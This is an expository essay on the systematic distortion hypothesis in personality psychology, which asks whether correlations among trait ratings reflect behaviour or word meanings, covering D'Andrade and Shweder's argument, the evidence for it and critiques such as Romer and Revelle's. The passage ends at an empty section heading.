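# The systematic distortion hypothesis: do trait ratings reflect behaviour or the meanings of words?

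## Why two trait ratings can go together

A trait rating is a judgement, on a numbered scale, of how well a word or statement describes someone. A manager might give an employee 6 out of 7 for "punctual" and 5 for "reliable". Much of what psychologists know about personality rests on such ratings, and certain ratings regularly go together. For example, employees rated high on "punctual" are usually rated high on "reliable" too. This may be because people who arrive on time also keep their word. But the two words also overlap in meaning, so a manager who has only ever noticed when people arrive could fill in both numbers from that alone. According to the systematic distortion hypothesis, which the anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder put forward, the pattern in ratings made from memory comes mostly from the meanings of the words and only slightly from how people behaved.

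Two trait ratings might go together for reasons other than behaviour or the meanings of words, and it helps to list all the possible reasons before asking which ones explain the link.

### From a pair of items to a factor

Each word or statement on a questionnaire is an item. Suppose managers rate 200 employees on "punctual" and "reliable". The correlation between these items is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise in perfect step, −1 if one falls in perfect step as the other rises, and around 0 if they have no tendency to move together. The correlation is calculated across subjects, the people being rated, so a single employee's two scores have no correlation. There would also be no correlation to calculate if all 200 employees had the same punctuality score, whether high or low.

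With more items, every pair has its own correlation, and psychologists usually set these out in a correlation matrix, a table with the same items down the side and along the top. *n* items make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 items give 105 correlations and 100 items give 4,950. That is too many to take in, so psychologists condense them into factors. A factor is a dimension computed to summarise a group of items that correlate with one another.

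One example is an idealised correlation matrix that Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, take from the psychologist Jerry Wiggins. Eight words are evenly spaced around a circle in this order: dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm, extraverted. Neighbours correlate at .71, words two steps apart at 0, and words on opposite sides at −1. Two dimensions, one running from dominant to submissive and the other from warm to cold, reproduce all 28 correlations. "Arrogant", for instance, is halfway between "dominant" and "cold", and its correlations with the other seven words follow from that position.

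The rating structure is the pattern of correlations among a set of items, together with the factors drawn from it. The best-known result for trait words is the Big Five, which *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality* (Saucier, 2007) lists as Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Emotional Stability and Intellect. Factors are calculated from the correlations and add no independent evidence, so if the correlations come from the meanings of words, the factors do too.

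### Five sources of one correlation

In *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) distinguish five ways in which a correlation between two ratings can arise. They separate the characteristics of the people being rated, which exist whether or not anyone judges them, from raters' judgements of those characteristics. For example, how many minutes late someone is for meetings is a characteristic, while a rating of 6 for "punctual" is a judgement.

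Two of the five reasons involve only the people being rated. The characteristics behind the ratings may have a common cause. For example, a brain injury can produce both headaches and dizziness, so ratings of the two symptoms correlate. That correlation should disappear among patients who all have the injury or who all lack it. Alternatively, one characteristic may cause the other. A man who gets into fights easily may lose his job more often as a result.

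Shared meaning works differently. Judgements of "punctual" and of "reliable" may both draw on the same characteristic, the minutes late. "Reliable" is the broader word and also draws on other things, such as how long a person takes to give back what he has borrowed. Leising and colleagues put a number, a path, on how strongly each characteristic affects each judgement, with everything in standard units. If shared meaning is the only thing at work, the correlation between the judgements is the product of two paths:

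*correlation = (path from characteristic to first judgement) × (path from characteristic to second judgement)*

They treat this product as the two items' semantic similarity, or closeness in meaning. In practice, researchers usually estimate it by asking people how similar two items are or by computing it from text. Suppose promptness affects "punctual" with a path of .9 and "reliable" with a path of .4. The correlation between the items is then .9 × .4 = .36. Now suppose returning borrowed things also affects "punctual", with a path of .1, and "reliable", with a path of .6. If the two habits are unrelated, this adds .1 × .6 = .06 and brings the correlation to .42.

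In this imaginary office, people who arrive on time are no more likely than anyone else to return a book. The two ratings still correlate, and neither is false, because each is based on something the employee does. But it would be wrong to conclude from the correlation that people in the office have a general disposition to be dependable that shows in both promptness and returning books.

In a second office, such a disposition does exist, and it affects each habit with a path of .8. Managers rate "punctual" from arrivals alone and "returns what he borrows" from returns alone, each with a path of .75. The correlation between the ratings is again .36 (.75 × .8 × .8 × .75). But here the habits also correlate, at .8 × .8 = .64, so it is sensible to lend a book to a punctual colleague. Because the ratings correlate equally in both offices, that correlation alone cannot distinguish one office from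 the other.

Leising and colleagues distinguish the two mechanisms by when they operate. A common cause operates before anyone judges, whereas shared meaning operates only while someone is judging. We can therefore tell the two offices apart without judges, by recording arrival times with a clock on the door and loans in a ledger, then correlating the two records. The correlation of .64 remains in the second office, where there is a common cause, but the records in the first office are uncorrelated because only shared meaning linked the ratings. Adding a second judge would not separate the mechanisms in this way. If Paula rates everyone's punctuality and Peter rates everyone's reliability, both may still base their ratings on how many minutes late people are.

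Two ratings can also go together because of how much the rater likes the subject, which psychologists call the halo effect. A rater who likes someone rates them higher on flattering items and lower on unflattering ones, so "joyful" and "jealous" correlate negatively even if joy and jealousy are unrelated. The arithmetic has the same form as before, except that the paths now run from liking to each judgement. *Correlations between person-descriptive items are predictable*, a set of preregistered analyses, derives a prediction from this. If the scale's midpoint is subtracted from each item's desirability rating, the product of the two results should predict the correlation between the items. On a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4, items rated 6 and 6 give 2 × 2 = 4, and items rated 6 and 2 give 2 × −2 = −4.

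There is good evidence that liking, or something close to it, affects the structure of trait ratings. Saucier reports that when researchers force the ratings of many trait words into a single factor, desirable words of all kinds gather at one end and undesirable words at the other. Leising and colleagues describe a more direct test by Pettersson and colleagues in 2012, who had people rate themselves on sets of four words such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". "Assertive" and "overbearing" describe much the same conduct, one favourably and one unfavourably, while "modest" describes roughly the opposite. The general factor nonetheless grouped words of the same tone, whatever their content. Overlap in meaning cannot explain this, because it would separate "assertive" from "modest".

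It is harder to say how large the effect is on ordinary ratings. Leising and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 samples by Chang, Connelly and Geeza, also from 2012. Ratings of different traits correlated at .16 on average when both came from the same informant, but at only .03 when one came from the subject and the other from an informant. Most of the correlation was therefore specific to the rater, but raters' likes and dislikes are not the only things that affect their ratings.

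One of those other things is the last of the five sources, a rater's habit in using the scale. If Peter tends to agree with any statement and Paula does not, Peter gives his subjects higher numbers on every item, and this alone makes all the items correlate positively. A questionnaire can guard against this with reverse-keyed items, worded so that agreement indicates a low level of the trait. Peter's habit raises the scores he gives on both "is punctual" and "is often late", although the meanings of the two items should make one score low when the other is high.

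Leising and colleagues think that any actual correlation is likely to be a mixture of all five.

### Believing that traits go together

The scheme omits one candidate explanation. In an appendix of simplifying assumptions, Leising and colleagues set aside "illusory correlations", cases in which raters think that two characteristics go together when they do not. A rater's beliefs about which traits go together are called an implicit personality theory. Someone who believes that kind people are usually clever may rate a kind stranger as highly intelligent without any evidence of it. This is not semantic similarity, because "kind" and "clever" are not near-synonyms. It need not be halo either, since a rater with no feelings about the stranger could make the same inference.

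The three are easy to confuse because they often predict the same correlations. Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2020), in *Trait knowledge forms a common structure across social cognition*, tried to isolate the beliefs. They asked one group of people questions such as whether kind people are often intelligent, for all 105 pairs of 15 traits, and had other groups rate faces, famous people and social groups on the same traits. The pairs that people believed went together were largely the pairs whose ratings correlated. The rank correlation between the beliefs and the rating correlations was .80 for faces, .74 for famous people and .78 for social groups. The match remained after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the traits were, which is evidence that halo isn't the whole explanation.

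The match could still have come from the words, since both tasks used the same ones. In a second study, the researchers therefore replaced the trait words in the rating tasks with descriptions of behaviour, asking for instance whether a face belonged to someone likely to agree with others. The match with the original beliefs fell to about .57 in all three cases. They take the remaining match as evidence that it reflects beliefs about people and not merely synonymy. That seems fair, but a description of kind behaviour is still close in meaning to "kind", so changing the wording only weakens the link to meaning.

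Their experiment is more persuasive on this point. Each of 141 participants read a fake science article reporting either that two traits, such as "friendly" and "intellectual", go together or that they tend to exclude each other, and then rated faces. The slope linking the two traits was negative in both groups, and the difference was small: −.084 among those who had read that the traits exclude each other and −.037 among the rest. But everyone rated the same faces, and the meanings of the words had not changed, so the difference must come from what the participants had been led to believe.

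An implicit personality theory can be correct. Stolier and colleagues compared the same table of beliefs with the correlations among 307,313 people's answers to a standard personality questionnaire, and found a rank correlation of .77. They suggest that people learn how traits really combine. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the beliefs match behaviour, because the questionnaire answers are themselves ratings. If shared meaning or shared beliefs shaped how people described themselves, the two tables would agree however those people behaved.

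Evidence from questionnaires also shows that items can correlate very highly without being synonyms. In *Using Retest-Adjusted Correlations as Indicators of the Semantic Similarity of Items*, Wood, Lowman and colleagues distinguish between items that give the same information about people, which correlations measure, and items that mean the same thing, which human judges have to decide. "I am a hard worker" and "I work hard" meet both criteria. Henry, Wood and colleagues, in *Using multi-rater and test-retest data to detect overlap*, describe 402 pairs that Wood and colleagues picked for their very high correlations. Judges agreed that only 18 of these pairs were at least very similar in meaning, and that just two meant the same thing. Henry and colleagues attribute the other high correlations to causes in the people themselves. For example, being assertive and being confident may reinforce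 each other or have a common cause. That may be right, but a rater's belief that assertive people are confident would also produce a high correlation. Items can also partly overlap in meaning, so the count rules out synonymy as the explanation for most of these correlations, but not partial overlap.

### Three tables

D'Andrade and Shweder compared whole tables instead of looking at one correlation at a time. As Romer and Revelle describe it, the method needs three tables, all with the same items in the same order. The first holds the correlations among ratings that people make from memory. The second holds the correlations among coded behaviours, meaning behaviour that observers record under set rules as it happens or from video. The third holds the similarities in meaning between the items, usually from people who judge the words without rating anybody. Since every pair of items has a cell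 in each table, a researcher can correlate the matching cells of any two tables, and the result is called a matrix correlation.

Here is a miniature case with four items and therefore six pairs. The numbers are invented, and the similarities run from 1 to 7.

| Pair of items | Correlation of ratings | Correlation of coded behaviours | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| punctual, reliable | .60 | .20 | 5 |
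| talkative, sociable | .70 | .10 | 6 |
| punctual, talkative | .00 | .10 | 2 |
| punctual, sociable | .10 | .00 | 1 |
| reliable, talkative | .00 | .20 | 1 |
| reliable, sociable | .20 | .00 | 3 |

The ratings column correlates at .96 with the similarity column and at .22 with the behaviour column, while behaviour and similarity correlate at .21. The ratings match the similarity in meaning between the words far more closely than they match the behaviour, as the systematic distortion hypothesis predicts. Six pairs would be far too few for a real study. Even with many more, the usual significance tests would be misleading, because each item appears in several pairs and the cells are therefore not independent.

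The behaviour column shows whether the ratings are distorted. A close match between ratings and meanings is not evidence of distortion by itself, because a language might well have words with similar meanings for things that people really do together, and then all three columns would agree. The three tables also cannot separate the effect of meaning from that of belief. If raters believe that talkative people are sociable, and the words are also close in meaning, the ratings will match the similarity column whichever explanation is correct. Separating the two requires a fourth table, of the raters' beliefs, or subjects about whom those beliefs and the facts are likely to differ.

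## How the hypothesis was stated and supported, 1931–1982

Psychologists were comparing ratings with records of behaviour long before D'Andrade and Shweder. In 1931 the American psychologist Theodore Newcomb published a study of 30 boys at a summer camp. The camp's counsellors kept daily records of what each boy did, and later rated the boys on the same kinds of behaviour from memory. Newcomb could therefore calculate from both the records and the ratings how strongly two behaviours went together. Behaviours that he took as signs of the same trait correlated at about .49 on average in the ratings, but only about .14 in the daily records.

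Since the boys were the same in both calculations, either the counsellors' ratings from memory overstated how closely the traits went together or the daily records understated it. Newcomb attributed the difference to what he called a "logical error" by the counsellors, in which a rater gives similar scores to traits that seem to belong together. Unlike the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike had described in 1920, this error does not depend on whether the counsellor likes the boy.

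The low correlations in the records might also be due to random error, which pulls correlations towards zero. Two behaviours that really correlated at .49 would correlate at .14 in the records if only about 29% of the variation in each record came from real differences between the boys and the rest came from chance. Such records would be very poor, but the gap between .49 and .14 doesn't by itself rule them out.

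### Familiar factors without familiar people

By the 1960s psychologists were routinely drawing factors from ratings, and some began to wonder what the factors described. In 1964 Stanley Mulaik had one group of raters score real people on a set of trait scales and another group score trait words on the same scales. The second group had no person to describe and could only consider, for example, how far "stubborn" implies "unfriendly". The two sets of ratings nonetheless produced similar factors, so finding such factors in ratings of people does not show that they came from the people. They still might have, since raters may have learned from experience how traits combine and used that knowledge to score the words.

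In 1966, Frank Passini and Warren Norman asked students to rate one another after less than 15 minutes in the same room, without being free to talk. The ratings yielded the same five factors that Norman had found earlier when people who knew each other well used the same scales. These factors were forerunners of the Big Five.

The students may have based some of this on what they could see, since clothes and posture are probably some guide to how outgoing a person is. It is much harder to believe that they could tell from fifteen minutes of silence who was scrupulous and who gave up easily, let alone how those two traits went together across the group. They must have filled in most of the pattern from their existing beliefs about people or their knowledge of words. So finding the five factors in close friends' ratings is no evidence that the friends were describing what they had seen, though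 friends might still arrive at the same factors by watching each other for years.

### The argument of D'Andrade and Shweder

D'Andrade came to the problem from anthropology. The title of his 1965 essay, *Trait Psychology and Componential Analysis*, refers to a method of breaking the meanings of words into parts, which anthropologists used on words for relatives. "Uncle", for instance, breaks down into male, a generation above the speaker, and not a direct ancestor. The analysis shows how speakers of a language classify their relatives, but not how those relatives behave. D'Andrade thought that psychologists had analysed the meanings of trait words in a similar way and had mistaken the result for a description of people.

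Shweder (2020) quotes the essay's opening warning about how easy it is to "confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language" in *Roy G. D'Andrade*, a memoir of his colleague. Shweder came across the essay in 1968 and spent the next ten years, including his doctoral research, on the questions it raised. He and D'Andrade met after Shweder returned from fifteen months of fieldwork in India, and together they developed the systematic distortion hypothesis.

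The essay's main example was extraversion. English speakers group "talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable" together, and D'Andrade argued that they do so mainly because the words are similar in meaning. Whether people who talk a lot also take more risks is a separate question, and ratings made from memory were, in his view, a bad way to answer it. As he and Shweder developed the argument over the next fifteen years, it ran like this:

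1. When observers count behaviours as they happen, behaviours that supposedly express the same trait correlate only weakly across people.
2. When people rate the same behaviours from memory, the correlations are much higher.
3. The pattern of those higher correlations closely matches how similar the items are in meaning, according to judges who have rated nobody.
4. The raters have therefore put similarity in meaning in place of what they saw, probably without noticing.
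5. Broad traits that psychologists infer from such ratings are, to a large extent, a product of the method.

A well-known critique already supported the claim that behaviours correlate only weakly. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel had argued that behaviour depends much more on the situation than theories of broad traits allowed. One example concerns "dependency" in children. Classroom observers found that the children who often sought help from the teacher were not typically the ones who sought attention or physical closeness. Yet when adults rated children from memory on these three behaviours, the ratings correlated highly. Shweder describes Mischel's and D'Andrade's critiques as complementary, because Mischel drew attention to how little the behaviours had in common and D'Andrade offered a reason why psychologists had believed otherwise.

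The argument is weakest where it infers distorted memory from the match between ratings and word meanings. The meanings may instead have affected what a rater noticed in the first place, which he may then have remembered accurately. Romer and Revelle point out that D'Andrade and Shweder seem to have assumed that observers can record behaviour accurately as it happens. On that assumption, any influence of meaning that appears in the ratings but not in the records must have entered later. Without it, the same data are also compatible with distorted perception and accurate memory.

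Shweder gave the hypothesis its most exact form in 1982. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, quote its central claim that people making inferences about personality substitute propositions about "what is like what" for propositions about what is likely. On this account, memory has the same bias, so people recall conceptually related behaviours as if they had occurred together. The table of rating correlations should therefore look unlike the table of behaviour correlations and should reproduce the table of similarities in meaning. If either prediction fails, that counts against the hypothesis.

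### Why likeness would stand in for co-occurrence

Shweder argued, most fully in 1977, that even raters who have watched people for weeks rely on similarities in the meanings of words because correlation is harder to grasp than resemblance.

Someone who has met 100 people might want to know whether talkative people tend to be adventurous. If 30 of the 100 were talkative and adventurous, 30 were talkative and cautious, 20 were quiet and adventurous, and 20 were quiet and cautious, then the two traits are unrelated, because half of the talkative people and half of the quiet people were adventurous. Seeing this requires all four numbers, including the number of quiet, cautious people, who are probably the hardest to remember and seem irrelevant to the question. It is far easier to recall some of the 30 talkative, adventurous people, or to notice that "talkative" and "adventurous" seem to describe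 the same sort of person.

The psychologist Loren Chapman had already found an error of this kind in experiments published in 1967. He showed people pairs of words, each equally often, and then asked how often they had seen each pair. They overestimated how often they had seen pairs related in meaning, such as "bacon" and "eggs". Shweder drew on this work and on Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. By 1982 he was arguing that people rely on conceptual links when conditions make remembering difficult.

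Shweder also thought that the habit reached well beyond personality. Romer and Revelle report that he compared it to remedies among the Azande of central Africa, who, by his account, treated ringworm with fowl excrement because the two look alike. He thought that Westerners make the same mistake about traits, taking a resemblance between two things as evidence that they are connected in the world. He even said that the failure to report correlations accurately indicates "the absence of a concept of correlation in normal adults".

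The two explanations make different predictions about a rater who keeps good notes. If the trouble is an overburdened memory, the notes should help him do much better. If ordinary adults lack the concept of correlation, they won't help much, because he won't know what to do with them. The comparisons between ratings and records fit the memory explanation well enough, but they provide little support for the claim that adults lack the concept, because people can understand what a correlation is and still fail to work one out from several weeks of unrecorded impressions.

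Similarity in meaning may also be a reasonable guide to how behaviours actually correlate. In *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, Semin and Krahé (1988) later found that judgements of similarity in meaning correlated at .61 with the actual correlations for pairs of behaviours that Newcomb had recorded in the 1920s, though they tested only seven pairs.

### Seven studies and a family on videotape

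D'Andrade in 1974 and Shweder in 1975 began to gather evidence for all three tables. D'Andrade recommended that observers use a simple coding scheme to count how often each kind of behaviour occurs. Typically, an observer watches for a short period, gives a 1 to the category that best fits what the person did and a 0 to all the others, and adds up the scores for each category over many periods. The observers then rate the same people from memory.

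In 1979 Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies that allowed all three comparisons. The correlations among coded behaviours were small and often near zero, while those among ratings were larger. Romer and Revelle give the average matrix correlations:

| Tables compared | Average matrix correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and meanings | .75 |
| Behaviour and meanings | .26 |
| Behaviour and ratings | .25 |

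A researcher who wanted to predict which items would go together in a set of ratings would therefore have done far better to ask strangers about the words than to watch the people being rated. The ratings matched the meanings of the words closely and the behaviour poorly, as the hypothesis predicted, and this is the main evidence for it.

If the ratings had matched the meanings only because English has similar words for behaviours that really occur together, the figure of .26 should also have been high.

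The following year Shweder and D'Andrade reported a study that D'Andrade had carried out with a videotape of a family, again comparing all three tables. With a tape, the coders and the raters can watch exactly the same events. A summer camp counsellor who rates a boy may have seen things that never got into the daily record, so a mismatch between the rating and the record need not be an error. The ratings from memory again resembled the meanings of the terms more than they resembled the coded behaviour.

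The videotape study was a harder test for the hypothesis because it used only words for concrete acts. Semin and Greenslade single it out as the exception, observing that most of the evidence for the hypothesis came from adjectives such as "honest", or from a mixture of such adjectives and words for concrete acts. Raters can't see honesty directly. They have to interpret what they have seen before they can apply the word, and they might well rely on its meaning while doing so. If ratings of concrete acts also shift towards the meanings of the words, the problem can't just be that trait words are vague. However, Semin and Greenslade had run a similar study in 1984, and their results did not support D'Andrade's.

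### Holding meaning constant

Behaviour and ratings were both somewhat related to meaning, which alone would make them correlate to some extent. The correlation of .25 between them therefore does not establish that raters were even partly guided by what people did. A partial correlation takes this into account by estimating how strongly two things are related when a third is held constant. Here the question is whether, among pairs of items equally close in meaning, the pairs whose behaviours correlate more also have higher correlations in the ratings.

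If meaning were the only link between the two tables, they would correlate at .75 × .26 = .195. The partial correlation subtracts this from the .25 and then rescales what remains:

*ratings and behaviour, meaning held constant = (.25 − .75 × .26) ÷ √[(1 − .75²) × (1 − .26²)] = .055 ÷ .639 ≈ .09*

The same calculation for ratings and meanings, with behaviour held constant, hardly changes the original figure:

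*ratings and meanings, behaviour held constant = (.75 − .25 × .26) ÷ √[(1 − .25²) × (1 − .26²)] = .685 ÷ .935 ≈ .73*

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one table accounts for in another. Meaning alone accounts for about 56% of the variation in the rating correlations (.75² = .5625), and adding the behaviour table as a second predictor raises this by about a third of a percentage point. Behaviour alone accounts for about 6%, and adding meaning raises this to about 57%.

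These numbers are only illustrative, because the calculation uses averages from seven different studies, and a partial correlation calculated from averages can differ from the average of the studies' partial correlations. Suppose there were two studies, and ratings correlated .75 with meanings in both. In the first, behaviour correlates .42 with meanings and .05 with ratings. In the second, it correlates .10 with meanings and .45 with ratings. The averages are again .26 and .25. But with meaning held constant, the correlation between ratings and behaviour is −.44 in the first study and .57 in the second, so the raters in the second study would have been following behaviour quite closely. The averages alone cannot show whether the seven real studies differed in this way.

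The calculation also depends on the behaviour table being accurate. Critics objected that simple counts are too crude to show how behaviours are related. If so, both of the low figures would be underestimates. Shweder and D'Andrade replied that they were testing memory, not building a personality test. They argued that no one could know whether memory had distorted the ratings without something simple and direct to compare them with.

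### What the hypothesis does not deny

According to Romer and Revelle, Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that their conclusions left room for stable differences between individuals, but they rejected the belief that these differences are organised into the broad traits that ratings suggest. Shweder gives the example of people who are more anxious than others on aeroplanes. The hypothesis allows that such a person may be a nervous flyer all her life, but implies that she is not typically more anxious than other people at the dentist, even though the word "anxious" seems to cover both.

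Ratings can also be accurate for each trait but wrong about how the traits correlate. Suppose that how much people talk and how many parties they go to are unrelated. A rater bases "talkative" mainly on talking, with a standardized path of .8, but also lets party-going affect it, with a path of .4, because the two seem to him to go together. He rates "sociable" the other way round, with .8 for parties and .4 for talking. Each rating then correlates at .8 with the behaviour it is meant to describe, which is very good. But the two ratings correlate at .8 × .4 + .4 × .8 = .64, even though the behaviours are uncorrelated.

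Whether this matters depends on what the ratings are for. Someone who wants a talkative tour guide can safely use this rater's scores for "talkative", but a psychologist who takes the .64 as evidence of a general trait of extraversion will be misled. For the same reason, showing that people rated as talkative do talk more is not enough to answer D'Andrade and Shweder. It is good evidence that the rating is accurate, but it doesn't show whether talkative people are also sociable.

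Conversely, ratings can be wrong about individuals but right about how traits go together in the group. If a clerk mixed up the names on completed rating forms without changing the answers, the correlations between items, and therefore the factors, would stay the same, even though the forms now described the wrong people. If the original pattern was true of the group, it would still be true. For the same reason, Passini and Norman's five factors could not show whether any student had judged another correctly. The structure of the students' ratings might also have been wrong for the group as a whole.

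Shweder and D'Andrade did not always keep to the more modest version of their claim. According to Shweder, D'Andrade's 1965 essay held that broad tendencies such as extraversion were illusory. The seven studies can't establish that. They give good reason to distrust ratings from memory as evidence for such tendencies, but they could show that the tendencies don't exist only if the weak correlations among the coded behaviours were accurate, which depends on how well the behaviours were coded.

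## How personality psychologists answered it, 1979–1992

Shweder and D'Andrade published their review of seven studies as a reply to critics. In the article printed just before it, *How Relevant Is a Semantic Similarity Interpretation of Personality Ratings?* (1979), the psychologists Jack Block, Daniel Weiss and Avril Thorne objected that the behaviour counts were too thin and unreliable to be a standard for judging anyone's memory. The correlation between two counts also depends on what the observer decides to include under each heading. According to Semin and Greenslade, Block and his colleagues also complained that researchers had used the idea of similarity in meaning without working out what it was.

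Shweder and D'Andrade replied that a test of memory needs something simple to compare the memories with. This only partly answers the criticism. A simple count is easy to check, but the hypothesis is about the correlations between counts, and these can be badly wrong even when each count is easy to make.

### How unreliable counts hide a match

Suppose that the true correlations among a set of behaviours vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of .20, and that a table of rating correlations reproduces them perfectly. A researcher who doesn't know this counts the behaviours of 30 children. With so few children, chance moves each correlation up or down by about .18. Even if every count is perfectly reliable, the matrix correlation between the researcher's table and the ratings will be about

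*√[.20² ÷ (.20² + .18²)] = .74*

Now suppose that only a quarter of the variation in each count comes from lasting differences between the children, and the rest from which days the researcher happened to watch. Every true correlation shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the standard deviation falls from .20 to .05. That alone would do no harm, because a matrix correlation depends on the pattern in the table and not on the size of the numbers. But the chance error stays at .18, and it now swamps the pattern:

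*√[.05² ÷ (.05² + .18²)] = .27*

The ratings in this example are perfect, yet the researcher gets a matrix correlation close to the average of .25 that Shweder and D'Andrade reported for behaviour and ratings. Their seven studies may have had much better records than this. But nobody can tell how wrong the raters were from a correlation of .25 without knowing how reliable the counts were.

Unreliable counts of behaviour can't explain the correlation of .75 between ratings and the meanings of words, because that comparison doesn't use the counts. But they would also have lowered the correlation of .26 between behaviour and meanings, which was the evidence that behaviour, unlike ratings, doesn't follow the meanings of words.

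### One label or eight ratings

Romer and Revelle argued, more radically, that even perfectly reliable counts can give the wrong correlations. In most studies the observer assigned each act to the category that fitted it best. Someone who pats a colleague on the back and says "well done" is giving both praise and encouragement. An observer who has to choose one label may write down "praise" every time, so the count for encouragement stays at zero. When the same observer later rates that person from memory, he can give high ratings for both. The correlations from the counts and the ratings will then disagree even if he has forgotten nothing.

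The circle of eight words that Romer and Revelle took from Wiggins makes the effect easy to calculate. Imagine eight people, each of whom does one thing that perfectly fits one of the words. If the observer records only the best label, each word gets a single 1 and seven 0s. The mean for every word is 1/8 and the variance is 7/64. No two words ever get a 1 for the same person, so the covariance of any pair is 0 − 1/64, and

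*correlation = (−1/64) ÷ (7/64) = −1/7 ≈ −.14*

This holds for every pair, whether the words are neighbours or opposites. If the observer now rates each act on all eight words, with 2 for the word that fits best, 1 for its neighbours, 0 for words two steps away, −1 for words three steps away and −2 for the opposite, the squared scores for each word add up to 12. The products of two neighbouring words' scores add up to 8, so neighbours correlate at 8/12, or .67.

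| Pair of words | Wiggins's circle | Best label only | All eight rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| dominant, arrogant (neighbours) | .71 | −.14 | .67 |
| dominant, cold (two steps apart) | 0 | −.14 | 0 |
| dominant, introverted (three steps apart) | −.71 | −.14 | −.67 |
| dominant, submissive (opposites) | −1 | −.14 | −1 |

When each act gets only one label, the correlation between categories gets closer to zero as the number of categories grows. With 16 categories it is −1/15, or about −.07. This way of recording would therefore produce roughly the same near-zero correlations that Shweder and D'Andrade took as evidence that behaviours hardly go together. Watching for longer doesn't help if people behave consistently. With eight categories, a man who does four dominant things gets a 4 and seven 0s, and the correlations stay the same.

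Romer and Revelle then tried both methods on eight graduate students in psychology. Each student learned the names of eight invented men and then read 32 short sentences about them on a screen, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Each man had one place on the circle, and all four sentences about him used words that belonged there. The dominant man, for example, was described as self-confident, domineering, assertive and firm. Four of the students chose the best of the eight labels for each sentence, and the other four rated each sentence on all eight labels, from 1 to 7. All the students rated the men from memory on the same labels immediately afterwards. Romer and Revelle used Wiggins's circle for the table of meanings.

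| Tables compared | Best label only | All eight rated |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings and immediate coding | .40 | .71 |
| Meanings and memory ratings | .67 | .63 |
| Immediate coding and memory ratings | .45 | .91 |

As in the seven studies, the memory ratings of students who chose single labels resembled the meanings of the words more than they resembled what the students had recorded minutes before. This pattern disappeared among the students who rated all eight words. Reliability was high in both groups, averaging .85 and .91, so it can't explain the difference.

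Four students per group is very few, but the match between meanings and immediate coding ranged from .65 to .76 for those who used the full ratings and from .19 to .49 for the others. If the method made no difference, the chance that all four students who used the full ratings would have higher values than the other four would be only 1 in 70.

The figure of .40 may even make the single-label method look better than it is. A student who gave every sentence its intended label would have had −1/7 in all 28 cells, and a table of identical numbers can't correlate with anything. Any match therefore came from sentences that students gave an unintended label, probably a neighbouring one.

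### Where the meanings come in

Romer and Revelle distinguished three paths to interpret these results. Word meanings can affect how an observer describes an act at the time (path A), this description can affect what he remembers (path B), and meanings can also affect his memory directly, however he first described the act (path C). The systematic distortion hypothesis requires C to be large and B to be small. In the group that rated all eight words, A was .71 and B was .91. Their product is .65, almost the same as the observed correlation of .63 between meanings and memory, so C is not needed to explain the correlation.

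One student's results make this less convincing. The student's memory ratings of the men correlated at only .11 with the ratings he or she had given minutes earlier, yet the two tables of correlations matched at .92. The student may have remembered eight characters and mixed up their names, but may equally have forgotten most of the men and used the eight words consistently both times, so that any man who seemed dominant was also rated high on "arrogant" and low on "submissive". In that case the meanings of the words affected the memory ratings directly, as in path C, even though the calculation counts this as path B.

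A bigger problem is that the students never saw anyone do anything. They read trait adjectives and rated them on other trait adjectives. They couldn't have discovered whether dominant men tend to be arrogant, because no man in the experiment was described in both ways. When they gave "domineering" a high number for "arrogant", they were using their knowledge of English. D'Andrade could therefore say that rating every act on every word only moves the influence of meaning from the memory to the observation.

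Romer and Revelle would accept most of this, but they denied that it was a distortion. They argued that an act is only a set of movements until someone describes it, and that describing it means deciding how well each available word fits. If observers use the words correctly, related words should get related scores. They compared this to measuring rectangles. Length and width are separate concepts, so a scientist measuring a good variety of rectangles expects the two to be uncorrelated, and would suspect the instruments if they weren't. Similarly, when the items on a personality test correlate as their meanings do, it may just be that people have answered consistently.

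Romer and Revelle's argument works well for "praise" and "encouragement", since one remark can be both, but badly for "talkative" and "adventurous". A man who talks all evening has not taken any risks by doing so, and if an observer who has only heard him talk also rates him as adventurous, using the words consistently won't make the rating true. Whether the hypothesis survives their argument depends on how many of the correlations in personality research are between words that can describe the same act. We can't learn that from their experiment, because the eight words on the circle overlap by design.

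Romer and Revelle also went back to the older studies. For five of the behaviours that Newcomb's counsellors had recorded at the summer camp, they printed the correlations between each pair, from both the daily records and the later ratings. The ten correlations average about .16 in the records and .76 in the ratings. Romer and Revelle attributed much of the gap to the counsellors' recording one category at a time. That seems doubtful for some pairs. The quiet hour and meals were at different times of day, so recording how a boy spent the quiet hour can't have kept a counsellor from recording how much he talked at the table. If noisy boys were noisy everywhere, the records should have shown it, unless they were very unreliable.

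Newcomb had another reason to distrust the ratings. The counsellors agreed with one another almost as well about behaviour that one or none of them had seen, such as making the bed (.64), as about behaviour that many had seen (.71). He concluded that if they agreed this well when guessing, their agreement about the rest was worth little. Romer and Revelle thought the counsellors might have been making sensible predictions about unseen behaviour from what they had seen, as they could if boys differ in stable ways. But Newcomb gave no data on whether the guesses were right, and two counsellors with the same mistaken beliefs about tidy boys would also have agreed.

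Their criticism of D'Andrade's family videotape study is stronger. The coders could give one act several labels, but it isn't clear how carefully they were instructed to do so. "Advise" and "suggest" correlated at .00 in the coding and .51 in the ratings, and pairs with similar meanings averaged −.17 in the coding and .31 in the ratings. It is hard to see how people who advise more could fail to suggest more, unless the coders were choosing between the words. The family also had only four members, so each rank correlation was based on just six pairs of people, and one misjudged act could change it a great deal.

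### Overlapping acts on videotape

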